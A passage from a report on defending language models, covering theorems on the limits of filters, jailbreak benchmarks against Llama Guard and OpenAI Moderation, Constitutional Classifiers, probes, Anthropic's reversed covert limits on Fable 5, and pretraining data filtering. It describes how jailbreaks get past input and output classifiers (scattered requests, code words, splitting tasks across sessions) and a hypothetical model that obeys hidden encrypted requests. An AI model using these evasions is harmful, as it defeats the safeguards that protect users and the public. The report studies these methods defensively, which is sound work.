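The gap between t and t^ε limits which filters the theorem covers. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take well under a million steps. It doesn't cover a filter that always takes a hundredth of the model's steps, which may be closer to the real ratio between a guard model and a large chatbot. If repeated squaring has no shortcut at all, such a filter couldn't solve the puzzle either, but the proof relies on a weaker assumption. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability, which is more than they prove.

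### Filters that check answers or edit prompts

M′ answers the hidden request in plain language, so an output filter could still catch an obviously dangerous answer. Ball and colleagues therefore consider answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They prove that for every model M there are a model M′ of about equal speed and a measure of harm for which no efficient output filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

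In this proof, the puzzle is in the answer, and solving it takes far more time than the model or filter has. The measure of harm represents the outside world, which has enough time to solve it. Much real harm is easier to detect. If an agent tries to forward bank correspondence to a stranger, a program can check the recipient without solving a puzzle.

Another theorem covers filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them. It relies on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a text's wording, and holds only for edits that the watermark survives. No known watermark provably survives every edit, so the theorem doesn't cover a filter that freely rewrites each prompt. Such a filter might well destroy the hidden message without detecting it, because the message depends on the exact wording. The Sanitizer that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested rewrites every tool result in this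 way.

### What follows for real models

Gluch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that any given deployed model is vulnerable to such prompts. M′ is a new model, built around M to look for hidden puzzles. Any user could trigger M′ without sharing a secret with it, but only after somebody has built it. There is no reason to expect an honestly trained model to look for encrypted instructions in a request for a poem.

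Ball and colleagues reply that an outside party, such as a regulator who can't inspect a model's weights, needs a filter that works for every model, and one counterexample is enough to rule that out. But a developer who filters the input to its own model only needs a filter that works for that model. Ball and colleagues also argue that flaws that look contrived can turn out to be real, as in 2016, when a thief exploited one to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it isn't evidence that current models behave like M′.

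Their proofs support the conclusion that no filter much weaker than the model it guards is safe for every possible model. This is narrower than their broadest conclusion, that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. Developers have at least three ways to respond.

The first is to make the filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to make sure the filter was aligned. This objection is weaker for prompt injection, where the developer usually trusts the model and distrusts the email. A second copy of the model, without tools, can then act as the filter, as GPT-4.1 did in the PromptArmor tests. The main theorem doesn't rule this out, although Gluch and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to fool an equally strong filter with text designed for it. An equally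 strong filter doesn't help if the model is malicious and shares a secret key with the attacker. Ball and colleagues prove, under a weaker assumption, that no filter with a feasible running time can find the hidden requests in that case.

A filter can also read the model's internal states. The theorem covers only filters without access to them, and once M′ has decrypted the request, a probe might find it in those states. Ball and colleagues argue for the same reason that auditors should have access to a model's weights. A probe could still fail, though, and the builder of a malicious model could try to disguise its internal states. A probe also can't work until the model has started processing the text, so it can't support a strict policy of hiding attacks from the model. The safety layer could still stop the model partway and restart it without the text.

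The simplest response is to refuse anything the filter can't read. This would stop many ciphers, but it would also block some legitimate code and encoded files. It wouldn't stop the attack in the theorem, because that attack hides the harmful request in randomness that accompanies an innocent-looking prompt, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains. However, researchers used ciphers in the related attacks they demonstrated on commercial models, and refusing unreadable text could help a lot against those.

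### Detecting an altered input and classifying it correctly

Detection can be hard even when the filter has plenty of computing power. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, such as a photo with a few changed pixels. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting these inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the alteration.

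Suppose a detector labels a clean image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance R of it. It can then be turned into a classifier that handles alterations up to R/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within R/2 for one that it accepts, and use that one's label.

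The search always finds an image, because the clean image is within R/2. The image it finds is at most R/2 + R/2 = R from the clean image, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

This classifier is far too slow to use, because it has to search all nearby images for one that the detector accepts, and that search is intractable when the detector is a neural network, as it usually is. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that robustness depends more on data than on computing power. We should therefore be as skeptical of an impressive detector as we would be of an equally impressive classifier.

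Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector's results on small photos implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against alterations, while the best real classifier reached 30% against the same alterations. Most of the developers had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks.

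The result applies only loosely to prompt injection. The number of changed words can serve as a distance between two emails, but the proof concerns changes that leave the correct answer the same, and changing one word in an invoice can change the amount due.

### A defense that can abstain

A defense can do better if it is allowed to abstain. Gluch and colleagues summarize a theorem about such defenses from *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020). The theorem applies to classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that rules from the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer "yes" inside one interval on a line and "no" outside it have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points yes, no, yes.

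The theorem has four conditions:

- The correct rule belongs to a known class with VC dimension d.
- The defense has n correctly labeled examples from the honest source of inputs.
- It receives n unlabeled test inputs as a batch. An attacker who knows everything about the defense may have replaced any number of them.
- It has a procedure that finds the rule in the class with the fewest errors on any set of labeled examples.

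Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the defense gives wrong answers on at most a share E of the batch, and its rejection rule would exclude at most a share E of the original honest inputs, where

E = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

With d = 10, a million examples and 99% confidence, E is about 2%. The defense may reject any number of the attacker's inputs.

The defense first picks a rule that fits the training examples. It then looks for other rules that fit them equally well but disagree with the first on many test inputs, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. If the first rule were still wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the correct rule would be one of these alternatives, so the search would continue. The defense rejects few legitimate inputs, because they come from the same source as the training examples, on which all the rules agree.

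The lecture notes leave out the batch, but the 2020 paper shows that the batch is necessary. If every training example for the interval rule is a "no", a tiny "yes" interval could still contain the next input, so a defense that judges one input at a time must either risk an error or reject almost everything. With a batch, the defense can check whether suspiciously many inputs fall in the same place.

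A mail assistant usually has to handle each message as it arrives instead of waiting for a batch. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study inputs that arrive one by one, with the correct label revealed after each. They count every wrong answer and every abstention on an honest input as an error. If the distribution of honest inputs is known, a defense can keep the total over T inputs to the order of d² log T, where d is the VC dimension. Without that knowledge, an adversary can force the total up to the order of √T, even when d = 1.

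Nobody has shown that the rule for deciding whether a text is an attack belongs to a class with a small VC dimension. The abstention theorem also doesn't contradict the one about filters, because VC dimension limits how many examples a defense needs, not how long a rule takes to compute. For M′, a rule that correctly identifies harmful prompts would have to solve the puzzles.

### Why the limits apply to both deletion and warnings

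A safety layer can't delete or label an attack its detector misses, so these limits apply to both hiding and labeling.

Source marks and CaMeL avoid the limits because neither needs a detector, but M′ could still follow a hidden request in marked text.

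## Should a jailbreak attempt be stopped before the model reads it?

The hidden requests in those proofs come from the user, so removing a jailbreak usually means refusing the whole message. If a user wraps a question about making a nerve agent in a short story, deleting the question leaves a story that nobody wanted. The alternative is to let the model read the message and decide how to answer.

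Reading a jailbreak is also less dangerous than reading an injection. An injection can make an agent send private data to a stranger before anyone notices, but a jailbroken chatbot does no harm until part of its answer reaches the user. The safety layer can therefore let the model read the jailbreak and then block the answer. It has less time to act when the model is an agent with tools, because the agent's actions can do harm before it writes an answer.

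### Filtering requests and filtering answers

An input filter reads the user's request, and an output filter reads the model's answer. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six filters on 417 harmful requests disguised with published jailbreak methods. The table shows results for two of the filters guarding Mistral 7B, a small open model that rarely resisted these attacks by itself. Each cell gives the share of requests caught, then the share of answers caught, then the share of attacks that the filter missed in both the request and the answer.

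| Jailbreak method | Success with no filter | Llama Guard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for better wording (TAP) | 98% | 87% / 69% / 8% | 71% / 34% / 28% |
| Evolve the wording (AutoDAN) | 98% | 67% / 81% / 13% | 49% / 47% / 37% |
| Rewrite the request and nest it in a scenario (ReNeLLM) | 85% | 85% / 87% / 7% | 34% / 59% / 25% |
| Encrypt the request inside a coding task (CodeChameleon) | 42% | 43% / 74% / 20% | 3% / 36% / 64% |

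Neither position is always better. Output filtering helps most against encrypted requests, since the answer may be in plain language.

Running the same filter on both requests and answers helps less than it would if its misses were independent. Llama Guard missed 33% of the AutoDAN requests and 19% of the answers. If those misses were independent, about 6% of attacks would get past both checks, but 13% did. For TAP, the expected figure is 4% and the measured one is 8%. An attack whose request fools the filter is apparently more likely to produce an answer that fools it too.

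Xin and colleagues also tested the filters on undisguised harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same topics. They report one false positive rate for each filter, not separate rates for requests and answers. Llama Guard had 96% recall and a 6% false positive rate, while OpenAI Moderation had 77% recall and a 5% false positive rate. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, prompted to act as a filter, reached 99% recall but flagged 14% of the harmless requests. The original Prompt Guard flagged every harmless request, so its near-perfect scores against jailbreaks don't show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless requests were on sensitive topics, such as the history of bomb technology, so ordinary traffic would cause far fewer false alarms.

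The filters did much worse once the attacker took them into account. TAP normally keeps revising a prompt until a judge model rates the answer as fully harmful. When the researchers also required the answer to pass OpenAI Moderation, the attack's success rate against the filtered system rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without any filter. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters still make jailbreaking take more effort, but the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4, which is little extra work for an automated attacker.

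### Reading the request and the answer together

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a stronger pair of filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier read the request, and another read the answer as the model wrote it. Language models generated training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23% more computing power.

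*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get around a pair of input and output classifiers. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking computer program and ask the model to put them together and answer, so the input classifier checks what looks like an ordinary program. An attacker can also ask the model to answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, so that the answer looks like a recipe when the output classifier checks it.

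The successor system uses an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks each new batch of the answer against it. The scattered question becomes easier to recognize once the model starts to assemble it, and the code words are easier to interpret alongside the request that defined them. Chua and colleagues' work on jailbreaks also suggests that checking the answer helps, since the model's internal signal of harm often returned once the model began to answer.

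These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer. An attacker who wants a weapon recipe may therefore get a flawed one. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

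To compare systems, Anthropic had testers look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
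|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The counts are too small to rank the last three systems. Across all three, testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate for the separate classifiers. Some of that difference may come from changes in the guarded models, the questions and the testers' rewards.

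Testers in the reward program found no strategy that got answers to all eight questions from either of the two systems that use less compute. Experts outside the program did find such strategies against the one with two exchange classifiers, but they needed a lot of work and automated tools. The refusal figures are more reassuring. They include correct refusals, so the newest system wrongly refused at most one ordinary request in 2,000.

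An exchange classifier can still miss an attack that spans several conversations. Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers for hacking follow the same general design, and Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack them. In ten sessions, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining a type of vulnerability. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, but the split requests never mentioned it. Four of the sessions led to a working exploit, each time because a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

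Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for comparing such results, based on how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort it takes and how easily others could find it. By those criteria, the Trajectory Labs results were limited, because each method worked on a single task and took a lot of manual effort.

### A classifier that needs the model to read first

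The newest system is cheap because it reuses calculations that the guarded model has already done. A linear probe joins the model's hidden states from every layer at token t into one list of numbers, ψₜ, and computes a score:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

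The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. A harmful exchange may begin with a paragraph that could just as well begin a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% chance of harm for that paragraph. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, which gives z̄ₜ, and weight the error at each position by

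exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄)

where the sum covers all positions in the exchange. A position with an average score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can then call the opening paragraph harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a lot. Averaging also prevents one unusual token from stopping an answer.

In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined both scores:

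final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe can be oversensitive because its alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. The combination also works better than two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. If the older pair of classifiers added about the original 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

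The probe can't measure anything until the model reads the request. A company that kept every attack from the model would therefore lose the probe, the part of the system that uses the least compute, and would gain little protection.

### Letting the model judge the request

A classifier can allow or stop an answer, but a model can also give part of one. Anthropic describes a request for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model behind Fable 5.1 helped with the scene but left out the call's script, which would have worked just as well outside the novel.

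A safety layer can help the model judge a message by adding a warning to it. System prompts that Anthropic published for Claude in late 2025 describe notes that the company may attach to a user's message when it triggers a classifier. Claude still reads the whole message and decides how to respond. Since users control the rest of the message, they can write a fake note. Anthropic therefore states in the prompts that it never sends notes that loosen Claude's restrictions. If Claude follows this rule, a fake note can make it more cautious but not less.

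The Fable 5.1 system card reports related tests that measured the effect of the fixed safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The tests used clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in seven languages and ran without Anthropic's classifiers.

| Model | Harmful requests that got harmful help: without → with the prompt | Harmless requests refused: without → with the prompt |
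|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% → 0.47% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% → 0.46% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

The prompt cut harmful answers by a factor of 11 for Fable 5.1 but only 2.5 for Opus 5, and all four models refused slightly more harmless requests. As with the detailed policy for coding agents, adding such instructions only to flagged messages would probably avoid most of those refusals but wouldn't help with attacks the classifier missed.

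The effect may be smaller against a determined attacker, because these were mostly direct requests. In longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually pushed toward something harmful, results varied by topic. Fable 5.1 handled 84% of the child safety conversations appropriately without the prompt and all of them with it. On elections, the rate was 90% without the prompt and 88% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

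Developers can also train the model to apply safety rules without a reminder. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model on examples of reasoning that cite the relevant rules, but leaves the rules out of the prompt so the model has to learn them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply. OpenAI reported that this made its models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

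But reasoning before answering doesn't make a model's judgment fully reliable. Fable 5.1 always reasons first, yet it sometimes refused a request and then gave closely related practical details. In one test, it declined to name a drug dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's reviewers also found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. Some of these answers discouraged drug use, and the grading was deliberately strict, but an attacker could use the same pattern to extract a forbidden answer piece by piece.

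### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

A company can also let the model answer but secretly make the answer worse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it planned to do this for requests about developing frontier language models. But it would tell users when it passed their flagged requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

The original system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still respond, but Anthropic would limit its usefulness by changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal state or adjusting a small set of weights. The company expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It said it was concerned that the model could speed up other developers who might lack adequate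 safeguards.

Users could ask for this help openly, so these requests weren't jailbreaks. But they raise the question of what message a safety layer should show a user when it withholds help.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the plan "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized and reversed the decision within 48 hours. According to the Anthropic system card, revised on June 11, the company's apps now pass flagged requests to the latest Opus model and tell the user. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have the Opus model answer instead.

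Anthropic argued for keeping the safeguard hidden because a visible one helps people find wording that gets through. The company would then have to make the classifier broader, which would flag more harmless work, while a hidden safeguard could be narrower. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning and points to users who said, perhaps jokingly, that they had already learned which words to avoid.

He still considers secrecy the worse choice. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened it, and many more people will worry about this than the safeguard affects. He thinks openly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less harm. Anthropic's figure of 0.03% did little to reassure people, many of whom insisted the true rate was much higher.

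Visible decisions are also easier to correct. After the reversal, Anthropic asked users to report requests that it had flagged by mistake, which they can do only if they know about the flag. Visible decisions also help independent evaluators. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from deeplearning.ai, Fable 5's safeguards flagged science questions in outside tests and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. A log recorded each switch, so the evaluators could separate the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone from the mixed ones. Hidden changes to the model would have corrupted their results without leaving a record.

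Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that the leading lab should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Willison welcomed the visible notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Disclosure doesn't resolve either objection, but it lets people see how often the restriction affects them.

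### What a visible fallback costs

Passing a flagged request to an older model makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. Fable 5 needed this fallback because around 5% of ordinary requests triggered its safeguards, according to Mowshowitz. That is about 100 times the refusal rate of the newest weapons classifier. Hacking and biology are much broader topics than weapons, and they include a lot of legitimate work that looks like an attack.

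False alarms can fall without an obvious loss of security. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz notes that the safety classifiers triggered on 5% of one benchmark's tasks, down from 42%, with little change in measured resistance to attack. Part of that drop may come from a looser policy, because Anthropic now allows people to search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 also has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It resisted an automated attacker about as well, even though the attacker could see each block and go back to try something else up to 400 times. These results weaken the argument that a visible safeguard has to be very broad.

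The fallback can create a different weakness when the user isn't the attacker. If a harmless coding request triggers the hacking classifier, the older model takes over and also has to deal with any injection in the files. This weakness didn't show up in Anthropic's test with a fixed set of injections. The older model handled 23% of the runs, and attacks succeeded in 0.06% of those, compared with 0.07% of the runs that Fable 5.1 handled.

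In the coding tests with adaptive attackers, by contrast, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model. In the browser tests without injection safeguards, an older model took over in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks, although here too the rerouted attacks may have been harder to resist.

The older models also answer some harmful requests that the newer one would have refused, although their help may be less useful. And if a mention of hacking is enough to trigger the switch, an attacker could include one in an injection to move the user's task to a model that is easier to fool. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

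## Should dangerous material be removed from training data or kept with labels?

A company can block a dangerous answer only if it runs the model itself. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone can then run the model without classifiers or change its behavior with further training. These developers have to deal with dangerous material earlier, when they choose the training data.

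Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to predict each next token a little better, over hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly from the web. Facts, skills and manners all help with prediction, so the model learns all three. Many developers then add a shorter stage, midtraining, with more specialized documents. Finally, post-training turns the model into an assistant.

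Very little of the worrying text in pretraining data is an attack on the model. A virology paper, for example, isn't written to hijack an AI assistant. But as with adversarial inputs, the developer can either remove the paper or keep it with a label.

A developer may want to keep dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon, out of a model, or to prevent a behavior, such as writing abuse. These aims can call for different methods. A model that has learned insults does no harm if it never uses them, but one that has learned how to make a nerve agent is a risk even if it normally refuses to explain, because someone may find a way around the refusal.

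### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested removal on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the data for some of them. The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Llama 3.3 70B compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, which settles the matter for about 91% of them.
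2. ModernBERT, a small classifier, reads the remaining documents and drops those that score above a threshold.

Most documents need only a word search, so the classifier used just 0.83% as much computing power as the training itself.

The classifier prevents a lot of needless deletion. In the midtraining data, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 5.0%, so the classifier cleared almost half of what the blocklist had caught. For the pretraining data, the researchers used only the blocklist and removed 8.4% of documents, preferring to delete too much rather than too little.

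O'Brien and colleagues measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about viruses, genetic engineering and related topics. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always picking the longest of the four answers, while guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

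On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the hidden states that dangerous text produces. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

### Can someone put the knowledge back?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on text of their choice. EleutherAI, which co-led the study, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that refusal training and input filters are plausible protection only when people use a model through an interface its developer monitors. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo the earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

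They fine-tuned their own models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology that the filter was meant to keep out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the models with post-training defenses. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking had apparently suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights.

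The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, so the need for computing power would hardly stop anyone from going further. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would struggle most to find good data. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to collect. The attacker had an advantage in this test, because the fine-tuning data was the same collection Llama had drawn the blocklist from.

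An easier way around the filter is to put the missing facts in the prompt. For each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question that an expert could answer from memory and anyone could answer from the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking worked better against this attack because it interferes with how the model processes dangerous text from any source. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

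This weakness matters for agents, which can search the web for information missing from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could read the page without the model's help. Their reply is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining many papers, where the person may lack exactly the general skill that the model provides. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from the weakness by training a model without sensitive biology data and connecting it to a database of that material only for users the company trusts.

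O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the dangerous facts with false ones. Claude rewrote the biology documents to include errors, some subtle and some blatant, and the researchers mixed the rewritten documents into the midtraining data. This worked no better than deletion, and it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarized the models with biology, which helped them guess.

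### Smaller effects at two companies

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, with and without the text that a classifier judged harmful. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of the model's knowledge that survived was

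(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 67%

The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's dangerous knowledge, measured by how far it scored above guessing. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model was medium-sized and had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would remove from a model with a lot of it.

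It also shows that a classifier's test scores can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written policy, had the highest F1 score on test documents, at 0.96 compared with 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned model. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the researchers tried it as a second check after the small model. The model trained on data filtered this way had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filter at all. Language models had written the test documents, which probably didn't resemble real pretraining data closely enough for the scores to carry over.

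Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in October 2026, is the largest model with a published comparison of this kind. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the general coding tasks.

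The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The scores, including the one for a rival open model that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, were as follows:

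| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Removing dangerous material from the training data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model is still very good at these tasks.

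The effect was probably small for two reasons. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is a post-trained version of K3, so the removal apparently didn't affect what K3 had learned in pretraining. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill. A strong programmer with the source code can often work out how to break a program, whereas a model that never read about a biological virus can't work out its properties from first principles. In this respect, Moonshot's test is closer to the biology test with the abstract in the prompt, where filtering failed.

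Moonshot wanted to limit its model's hacking ability, not eliminate it. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid open weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability. The removal put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model on this measure instead of above it. It also left defenders with more capability than eliminating the ability would have. Moonshot argues that defenders can use open models to check older software that seldom gets a security review.

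### Labeling sentences as good or bad

The alternative is to leave the unwanted text in and teach the model to tell it apart. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a method called conditional training. A classifier scores every sentence in the training data, and a program puts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. A tagged document about a football match might look like this:

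| Tag | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Good | The visitors equalized in the last minute. |
| Bad | Only a moron would have let that goal stand. |
| Good | The replay is on Saturday. |

The tags are extra tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model learns to predict the tags and sentences together, with the loss

L = −log P(c¹, x¹, c², x², …)

where xⁱ is a sentence and cⁱ is its tag. It therefore learns what typically follows each tag. At deployment, the program places a "good" tag before the model's text, and the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed such tags in training.

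Korbak and colleagues tested this on small models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They generated 4,096 texts from each model and had a classifier rate how likely each was to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The average score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower. Models trained conditionally also produced less abuse when an automated attacker searched for prompts to provoke it. Using the tags throughout pretraining worked much better than adding them later, during fine-tuning.

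The study also compared tagging with removal, using the same classifier for both. The removal method discarded the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the remaining ones to make up the difference. Tagging gave better scores for toxicity and for leaking personal information, while removal gave better scores for writing Python code in the standard style.

This favors labels, but the comparison wasn't entirely even. The tags applied to single sentences, but the filter kept or discarded whole documents, so an insult in an otherwise polite article could survive the filter. A filter that cut individual sentences might have done better. The same classifier also chose the tags and graded the results, so it would have missed any kind of abuse it couldn't recognize in both the tagging and the grading.

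One drawback of a "bad" tag is that the model learns to continue from it, so anyone with the weights can start a prompt with the tag to get abusive text.

### Using the label as an alarm

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) labels potentially unsafe passages by inserting a special token at random positions within the text instead of putting a label in front of it. The inserted tokens amount to 5% of the passage's length, and they never appear in safe text. A model trained on this data learns to predict the token wherever the text is turning harmful.

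The developer can use this expectation at deployment. In ordinary beam search, a program extends several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. *Safety Pretraining* adds a penalty for continuations in which the model is likely to produce the warning token next. The label from training then works as a detector inside the model, somewhat like the probes described earlier, and adds little computation because the model already computes the probability of every token. The protection applies only when the model runs with this search, so someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid it by generating text in the usual way.

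### Why toxic text can make a model easier to clean up

Toxic text may be worth keeping in training data even without labels. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models on data with increasing amounts of toxic text, then applied several methods to suppress their toxicity. More toxic text made the models more abusive at first, but it also made them better at recognizing abuse and made the abuse easier to suppress.

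The explanation concerns how models represent ideas internally. Suppose a developer has found a direction v in the model's hidden states that corresponds to toxicity. The developer can push a state h away from it:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. This works well if v represents toxicity and nothing else. A model that has seen little abuse may represent it in the same direction as slang, anger or certain topics, so pushing hard enough to stop the insults also damages harmless writing. The models trained on more toxic text had a less entangled representation, and a developer could suppress toxicity with less damage. The benefit had a limit, because too much toxic data could make toxicity harder to control again.

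Removing toxic text can therefore make the finished model worse. O'Brien and colleagues note that this study and *Safety Pretraining* both found cases where models trained on filtered data and then fine-tuned for safety were less robust to certain attacks than models trained on unfiltered data. They also attacked some of the *Safety Pretraining* models and found that filtering out harmful text didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning, although filtering out biology text had worked well in their own experiments.

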